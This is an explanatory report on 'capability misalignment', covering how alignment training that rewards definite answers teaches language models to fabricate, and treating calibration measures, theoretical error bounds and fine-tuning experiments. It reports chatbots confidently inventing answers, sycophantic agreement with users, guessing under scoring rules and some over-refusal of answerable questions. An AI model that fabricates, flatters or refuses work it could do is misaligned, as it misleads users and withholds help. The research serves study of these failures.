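# Capability misalignment: how alignment training that rewards definitive answers leads language models to fabricate

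## What capability misalignment is and where the term comes from

Capability misalignment is a fault that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can develop in training. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then train it further to be helpful, a step called alignment. If alignment rewards definite answers, it can reward them even on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The model then learns to answer those questions too, often wrongly and in the same confident tone as its other answers. These false answers are one kind of hallucination. Hallucinations also have other causes, such as mistakes in the training text or randomness in how a model picks its words.

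Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the behaviour in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters can mean different things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, though the name does not fit the letters. DeepSeek, in its reasoning mode, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the article includes a real expansion, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

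Each of the three answers is a fabrication, meaning a specific, plausible and false statement given as fact. ChatGPT's answer still counts despite its opening hedge, which concerns the ambiguity of abbreviations rather than the model's own ignorance. None of the chatbots abstained. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"; Kalai and colleagues also count a request for more context.

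Definitions of fabrication vary a little. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use "factual fabrication" only for claims that nobody can check against established knowledge, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" during the building of the Eiffel Tower. They call an error such as Edison inventing the telephone a "factual contradiction". In this report, "fabrication" covers both. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adds to the definition that when a model lacks the knowledge, its answers to the same question tend to change between attempts.

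A model's knowledge boundary is the line between facts it can reliably recall from its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and facts it cannot. Huang and colleagues trace the boundary to two sources. Models fail to memorise much of their training text, especially rare facts, and other facts are missing from that text because they are too recent or because copyright keeps them out. In one of their examples, a sample answer links the disease phenylketonuria to the haemoglobin gene, when the cause is a mutation in the PAH gene. They attribute the error to how rarely such specialised medical facts appear in training text.

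The exact position of the line is harder to define. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, argued that existing research had not defined the concept adequately, and proposed four types of knowledge to replace the single line. Experimenters mostly use a working rule. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of when models should give up on a problem, has the model answer each question several times and counts the question as solvable if more than half of the answers are right. This threshold is a convention, since a model that is right four times in ten still has some basis for its answers.

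### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads text and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could follow. It learns grammar and many facts in the process. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark on how important the question is, since all of these occur in ordinary writing.

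Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a language model's output more conversational. Developers collect prompts and pair each with a good answer, often written by a person, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. It still learns by predicting the next token, but from different text.

In preference training, the model writes its own answers. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

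Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check of the final answer, such as comparing a mathematics result with an answer key or running code against tests. Only answers that pass earn a reward, unless the developers write a more detailed rule. A model that has gone through any of these later stages is called an aligned model, even if the alignment failed.

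### The history of the term

The idea predates the term "capability misalignment". In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. The electrical engineering and computer science department's page *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* announced it as a talk on the method behind ChatGPT. The news site The Decoder reported that Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it does not know teaches it to make answers up. Goldberg, a computer scientist, explained the argument at greater length that same month and credited it to Schulman.

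The term comes from the first version of the survey by Huang and colleagues, released in November 2023. They divided the hallucinations that alignment causes into two kinds, capability misalignment and belief misalignment. Citing Schulman, they described capability misalignment as the result of training data that require answers beyond what the model learned in pretraining. They noted that little research had addressed the problem, because nobody could say where a given model's knowledge ends.

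The survey's later version drops the label but keeps the argument in its section on supervised fine-tuning. Besides the mismatch in knowledge, Huang and colleagues now blame the practice of training models to complete every response, which gives them no way to express uncertainty. This second problem does not depend on which facts the training answers contain. A model fine-tuned only on familiar facts could still never see an example of declining to answer.

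Other researchers studied the same mismatch under other names. *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (2024) describes an inconsistency between the knowledge in the alignment data and the knowledge the base model has memorised. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the survey's first author, Lei Huang, and a partly different team including Feng called it "knowledge misalignment". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses no label and describes a mismatch between the factual claims that training answers require and what the base model knows. A search for "capability misalignment" alone will miss most of the relevant experiments.

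The original label still appears in a table of causes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (August 2025), with the gloss "Fabrication in specialized domains", which describes a symptom but not the mechanism. Two months later, Alansari and Luqman (2025) defined the term more broadly in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. They say capability misalignment arises when alignment training pushes a model towards "definitive answers" on matters it knows too little about. They cite Huang and colleagues for this, but Huang and colleagues were referring to the contents of fine-tuning data, whereas Alansari and Luqman refer to alignment training in general and then discuss RLHF, which they suspect of putting coherence and confidence ahead of factual accuracy.

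Capability misalignment has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means that the target answers in SFT data contain facts that the base model does not have. In the wide sense, it covers any case where alignment training requires or rewards answers beyond the model's knowledge boundary, whether through a target answer, a rater's preference or an automatic check.

The choice between the narrow and wide senses affects what counts as a solution. Goldberg, reasoning about SFT, concluded that reinforcement learning would solve the problem, because a model that invents answers will mostly be wrong, score badly, and learn either to rely on what it knows or to abstain. That holds only if wrong answers score lower than "I don't know". If both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right does better on average than abstaining, and reinforcement learning also encourages fabrication. The narrow sense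 excludes this possibility, so this report uses the wide sense from here on.

The wide sense also has the drawback of putting different mechanisms under one name. In SFT, the model learns to imitate someone else's answers in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the guess itself, and the reward makes similar guesses more likely. Evidence about one mechanism therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

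### Belief misalignment

Belief misalignment, the other half of the original pair, is a mismatch between a model's output and what it internally represents as true. The term "belief" here rests on studies of a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Huang and colleagues cite work that found signals in these activations that track whether the model's own statements are true. The standard example of belief misalignment is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. For instance, a model might correctly name Alexander Graham Bell when asked neutrally who invented the telephone, but name Edison after a user insists on Edison.

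In capability misalignment, the model does not know the right answer. The PGGB replies look like cases of this, but the replies alone are not enough to confirm it, because one of the models might have named the Production Guild if prompted differently. To tell the two faults apart, an experimenter has to test whether the model can recall the fact under other conditions.

In capability misalignment, the model lacks the relevant knowledge from the start. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which training worsened a model's conduct but left its general knowledge intact. Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B against its own beliefs about particular facts, and some of the resulting models became more broadly misaligned. Their scores on MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within about one point of the original model's, so a broad loss of knowledge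 does not explain the misbehaviour. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models still knew the particular facts in the fine-tuning data, because MMLU does not test recall of those facts.

Belief misalignment and capability misalignment can overlap. Schulman thought that models can, at least for simple questions, estimate whether they know the answer. If so, a model that confidently fabricates may have no belief about PGGB but still carry a signal that it is guessing, which its confident tone contradicts. Goldberg's description of the SFT problem, that supervised training "teaches the model to lie", also blurs the distinction. It is tidier to call a case belief misalignment if the model has the fact in question and says otherwise, and capability misalignment if it lacks the fact and answers anyway. The remedies differ because a sycophantic model needs training to state what it knows,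 while a model without the knowledge can only abstain, signal its doubt or look the answer up.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Whether a model answers beyond its knowledge depends partly on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In a classic example that Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. For language models, "calibration" has at least three meanings, and a model can be well calibrated in one sense but poorly calibrated in another.

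The most direct approach uses the model's probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each token, so multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability of each option. Free text is harder to score this way because several wordings of the same fact share the probability.

A second use concerns confidence stated in words, as when a model adds "I'm 90% sure" to an answer. Training shapes this statement as it does any other output, so it may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

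Calibration can also mean abstaining at the right times, which depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × L

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than L / (1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold, t. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, so answering is never worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being correct.

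A model can err on either side of the threshold. Over-refusal is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. *Knowing When to Quit* sorts a model's behaviour into four categories, according to whether the model can solve a question and whether it answered. Qwen3-32B answered questions it could not solve in 20% of cases and refused ones it could solve in 3.4%, an imbalance of about six to one. The study counts a question as solvable if more than half of the model's sampled answers are right, which amounts to a correctness threshold of 50%. A stricter threshold would reclassify some of the questions the model answered as unsolvable and increase the imbalance.

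For numerical confidence the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them with 90% confidence. It gets 36 of those 60 right, which is 60%, so the gap is 0.30. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

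A model's confidence can be uninformative even when its ECE is zero. The model in the example got 56 of its 100 answers right. If it had given 56% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but a user would have learned nothing about which answers to trust. ECE also depends on how one groups the answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

The Brier score avoids the grouping. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

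Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The model in the example scores 0.298. Assigning 56% confidence to every answer would score 0.246, and assigning 60% to the first group and 50% to the second would score 0.244. Both alternatives have an ECE of zero, but the second has a slightly better Brier score because it separates the better answers from the worse. The gap is small because the groups differ little in accuracy.

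## What a base model's probabilities say about its own ignorance

Pretraining tends to leave a base model's probabilities well calibrated, even though the model never learns to report its confidence. This is because pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which for a piece of training text x is −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gave to x. A text adds almost nothing to the average loss when its probability is near one, and a lot when its probability is low.

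Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a predictor gets the lowest average loss by giving each outcome a probability equal to its true frequency. Suppose "Paris" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time. A model that gives "Paris" 70%, and everything else together 30%, has an average loss of 0.696. If it gives "Paris" 60%, the loss falls to 0.673, and at 50% the loss is 0.693.

A model cannot adjust every prediction separately, so the example does not prove that a whole model ends up calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that covers groups of texts. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. Write p̂(A) for the total probability the model gives to these texts, and p(A) for the share of real text that falls among them. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that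 they add up to one again. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss L is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

If the model puts 30% of its probability on A but only 25% of real text falls there, the slope is 0.05, and making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. If the model puts too little on A, making s larger lowers it. Adjusting s stops lowering the loss only when the two percentages match, so training that has reached a minimum should leave a small gap between them. Kalai and colleagues call the size of this gap δ.

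The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, and it establishes only a weak form of calibration, because δ measures calibration at one cut-off, whereas the ECE covers every level of confidence. At the cut-off Kalai and colleagues use, a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

### Asking a model about its own answers

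Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how much of this calibration carries over to answering questions. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, mainly used base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to the letters matched how often each option was right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

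Calibration also depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Twenty worked examples did not fix this. This matters for fabrication because "none of the above" is the option closest to rejecting every answer on offer.

For open questions, the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped further. Without worked examples, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

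P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this number. They had the model answer each question 30 times and marked the answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

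The table gives the results for the largest model. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it cannot. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The second is the Brier score, where lower is better and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
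|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On trivia, P(IK) separated the two kinds of question well. After training on trivia alone, it also ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the story task, they were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%, because the model gave nearly every question a low probability.

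P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only the other did. For the second model, the figures were 47.7% and 40.9%. Part of the score is therefore specific to the model, but most of it seems to track general difficulty. P(IK) also requires separate training on answers marked right or wrong. Its success means that a base model contains information about what it knows, but doesn't show that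 the model uses this information when it answers.

### Calibration over meanings

Calibration over tokens is weak evidence of calibration over free-text answers, because different wordings of the same answer split its probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. They are naturally calibrated over tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

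In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", its confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

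In more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made no significant difference, even below a billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options, so the two results do not conflict.

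The explanation is a version of the rescaling argument. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. Reducing the probability of every wording of its most likely answer to those questions could lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

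The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so when it takes several steps of reasoning. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, their calibration worsened and they became underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

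Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the original model was well calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the test covered only one family of models and one set of school mathematics problems. The theory does not cover questions unlike the pretraining text, or questions about popular misconceptions, where the most common answer in that text may be false.

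### Why a calibrated model still fabricates

A base model can be calibrated and still fabricate. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model has no information about it except that it is a date. A calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates (ignoring leap years) a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects its lack of information. But generating an answer means picking one date, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Picking the most probable date doesn't help, because all the dates are equally probable.

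A chatbot's answers can look much like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is an aligned model, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove that pretraining caused it.

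A base model could also continue with "I don't know", but training teaches it to say so only as often as the training text does, and that text reflects what its writers knew. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it, so the model learns to put a date there even when it has never seen the right one.

Kalai and colleagues turn the birthday example into a general bound. They compare producing valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items for the judging task are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The language model acts as the judge: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 states that

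err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items it misjudges. |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V| / |E| is small when possible errors far outnumber valid texts. δ is the calibration gap from the rescaling argument, with 1/|E| as the cut-off. The theorem assumes the training text contains no errors.

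The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test. If the model accepts an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. But the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Valid texts that the model rejects each have a low probability under the model, but together they may make up a large share of real text. A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on low-probability texts as a whole. At most |V| / |E| of that probability can go to valid texts, so the rest goes to errors. The rejected texts make up only half as large a share of the test as they do of real text, so the factor of 2 applies here as well.

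For the unknown birthday, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so all of them are rejected. Only the valid date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The calibration gap is zero because no date lies above the cut-off. Theorem 1 then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which agrees with the true rate of 364/365 to two decimal places.

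A model can avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only repeating an error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that both kinds of model fail at the basic goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text. The first kind has a δ close to 1 because it puts almost all its probability on a phrase that is rare in real text, so the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

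By this measure, any model that abstains much more often than abstentions appear in its training text is miscalibrated, even if it abstains on the right questions. In the theorem, "calibration" means matching the training text, and a model can lose that match while getting better at reporting its own confidence.

### The singleton rate

Theorem 1 depends on err_iiv, which is hard to measure for a real model. For facts that follow no pattern, Theorem 3 replaces it with the singleton rate, sr, which one can in principle find by counting. Suppose the training data consist of N examples, each pairing a prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, with an answer or an abstention. A singleton is a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N.

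The singleton rate matters because of an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be one not seen before. An item seen once would have been new if it had come last, so many singletons suggest that many more items are still missing. Theorem 3 states that, with at least 99% probability over the facts and the training data,

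err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, and "min" takes the prompt with the fewest. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with N allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the data grow.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of the result in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives a lower minimum. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, 20 million of which appear only once, it subtracts 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points, to correct for valid responses and 1.46 points for sampling, which leaves an error rate of at least 18.0%. With a million examples and the same share appearing only once, the sampling term would be 11.8 points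 and the bound would fall to 7.7%.

The theorem also has an upper bound. In the supplement to the article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. When it has not seen the answer to a prompt, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

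In this construction, the model gets the singletons right because it has memorised them. It makes errors about people whose birthdays never appeared, and the 20% singleton rate is only an estimate of how often such people come up.

The result rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that every answer is equally likely in advance and independent of the others, so nothing the model learns about one person helps with another. It also assumes that each fact has a single wording, that the training text is free of errors, and that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text and multiple wordings would tend to raise the rate. Patterns in the facts would lower it, because a model that has learned when a first name was popular could guess a birth year better than chance.

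A low singleton rate does not guarantee few fabrications either, since the theorem sets only a minimum. National capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such facts less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

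### The earlier result and later tests

Theorem 3 extends the result of Kalai and Vempala, presented at a theory conference in 2024. They considered a model that generates text without a prompt and has no option to abstain. Each document states at most one fact, and the facts are arbitrary details such as who ate a tuna sandwich where and why. With at least 99% probability over the training data, they showed that

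hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7 / √n

MF is the "monofact" rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents, n. Their miscalibration term is stricter than δ because it compares the model with real text at many levels of probability. They also assume that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

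Kalai and Vempala warn that this bound doesn't prove hallucination is inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and further training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. The bound also doesn't cover systematic facts such as sums, which a model can work out from rules.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. In the same setting, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined how much probability a model puts on statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Hallucination requires innovation, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. The result depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true from false among unseen statements, so it has little bearing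 on subjects where models can generalise.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time. They varied the monofact rate, the share of facts that appeared once. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows.

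They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. These are small, old models trained on artificial data, so the experiments support the direction of the theory more than any particular hallucination rate for current systems.

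### Uncertainty in the spread of answers

Even when a base model invents a birthday, sampling it repeatedly reveals its ignorance. If it answers the same birthday question 50 times, the dates will scatter, and the most common one will usually appear only twice, which gives a semantic confidence of 4%. This overstates the true chance of 1 in 365, because 50 samples are too few to measure such small probabilities, but it is low enough to justify abstaining under almost any penalty for errors. For a famous person's birthday, most of the 50 answers would agree.

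Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question from their largest model and computed the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread. On trivia, the entropy was lower on average for questions the model got right.

Agreement among a model's answers was a less reliable sign of correctness for programming problems, where larger models often wrote many different solutions that all worked. Grouping answers by meaning handles different wordings of one fact, but it does not help when a question has several right answers. Agreement can also mislead if the training text repeats a false claim often enough for the model to learn it.

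Measuring the spread of a model's answers also takes many samples per question. A user who asks once sees only one date, and a guessed date looks the same as a memorised one. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when the spread is wide. It could also concentrate the probability on one of the guesses, which would make repeated answers agree without making them more likely to be right.

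## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

In supervised fine-tuning, the writer of a training answer usually knows the facts in it, but the model may not. Schulman and Goldberg argued that this difference in knowledge is enough to teach a model to fabricate, even if every training answer is true.

### The argument

Schulman described a pretrained network as a kind of knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that works on this store. The Decoder reported two examples from the lecture. In the first, the training data pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has this fact from pretraining, it learns to output a fact it has stored. In the second, the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer is "Solo". If the model lacks that fact, training still pushes it to give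 the answer, so it learns to answer even when it doesn't know.

Goldberg considered what happens when a model is fine-tuned on an answer it doesn't know. The model might memorise that one question and its answer. This does little harm but also little good, because fine-tuning is meant to prepare the model for questions outside the training data. The model might instead generalise from the example. Since it can't recall the fact, it learns to produce something of the right type, such as a film title when the question asks for a film. A model that generalises better from such examples therefore fabricates more.

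The argument applies only when the model has to answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply when a user asks for a summary of a supplied text, because the facts are in the prompt, or when a user asks for a story, because the user wants the model to make things up.

Even a true, well-written answer can teach a model to fabricate if it contains facts the model has not already learned, so more careful annotation would not solve the problem. Annotators would need to know which facts the model has learned, which vary between models. The same data could be harmless for a large model but teach a small one to fabricate.

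Conversely, if the target answer is "I don't know" but the model knows the answer, training teaches it to withhold what it knows.

Both problems arise when developers fine-tune a small model on a stronger model's answers, because the stronger model's knowledge differs from the small model's, just as a human annotator's does. Schulman's example was Alpaca, a model and dataset built this way from an OpenAI model's output. Goldberg expected the small model to make up answers when only the stronger model knew the facts, and to abstain on some questions it could have answered because the stronger model had abstained on them.

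Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that human raters liked models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which were fluent and confident, but that the models were less factual than ChatGPT on automatic tests. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning on unknown answers causes fabrication, since a smaller model would probably know less than ChatGPT however it was trained. Training on imitation data for one set of factual questions also closed much of the gap on that set.

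### An earlier version

Leo Gao had made a more general form of the argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate expert demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Suppose the demonstrator sees a question x and also knows some fact z that the model lacks. A model that imitates the demonstrator's answers a as well as it can will learn

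p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

Sampling from this formula amounts to picking a random value of z, weighted by plausibility, and then answering like someone who had seen that value. For an unknown birthday, the model picks a date and gives it as plainly as a person who had looked it up.

As in pretraining, the model learns to abstain only as often as the people it imitates. Gao pointed out that nothing in the output shows when the model is guessing. The argument applies to skills as well as facts. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely.

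Goldberg wrote that the argument about supervised training "provably holds", but the essay contains no formal proof. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model memorises individual answers or learns a general habit.

### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) directly tested the hypothesis that a model learns a "blind guess" from unfamiliar training examples and falls back on it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question. They reasoned that a model cannot easily fit the answers to unfamiliar questions one by one, but can still lower its loss by learning what such answers look like as a group. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples.

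The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For the first model, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. For the second, the right answer to each unfamiliar question was either B or C, in equal numbers. Guessing evenly among all four letters would give the second model an average loss of 1.39 on those questions, compared with 0.69 for splitting its probability evenly between B and C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even split over all four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

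They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They measured the base model's familiarity with each question by sampling 12 of its answers and counting the wrong ones.

- The first model saw the true answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- The second saw "I don't know" in place of the unfamiliar answers, and it increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar test questions.
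- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. Its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a test question was.

The third model shows that merely including examples of abstention isn't enough. They have to fall on questions the model cannot answer.

Kang and colleagues found the same kind of default under reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess on a four-option question scored −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0. The researchers also trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, the reward models tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct.

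These experiments support Goldberg's second possibility, that a model learns the form of an answer when it cannot learn its content, but they used only one fairly small model and short answers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a similar effect in longer responses. Fine-tuned models copied patterns and even individual words from their training answers, and this led to more hallucination. Simplifying the training answers made Llama 2 7B's responses more factual but somewhat shallower.

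### What happens to facts the model already has

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied how much of the training data was new to the model. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions generated from the database Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with 10 different sets of worked examples and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples for each set. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories, a method they call SliCK.

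| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All 10 top answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some top answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | No top answer is right, but some samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

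The "unknown" label was mostly accurate. Even after fine-tuning, no model in the comparison of the categories answered more than 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly.

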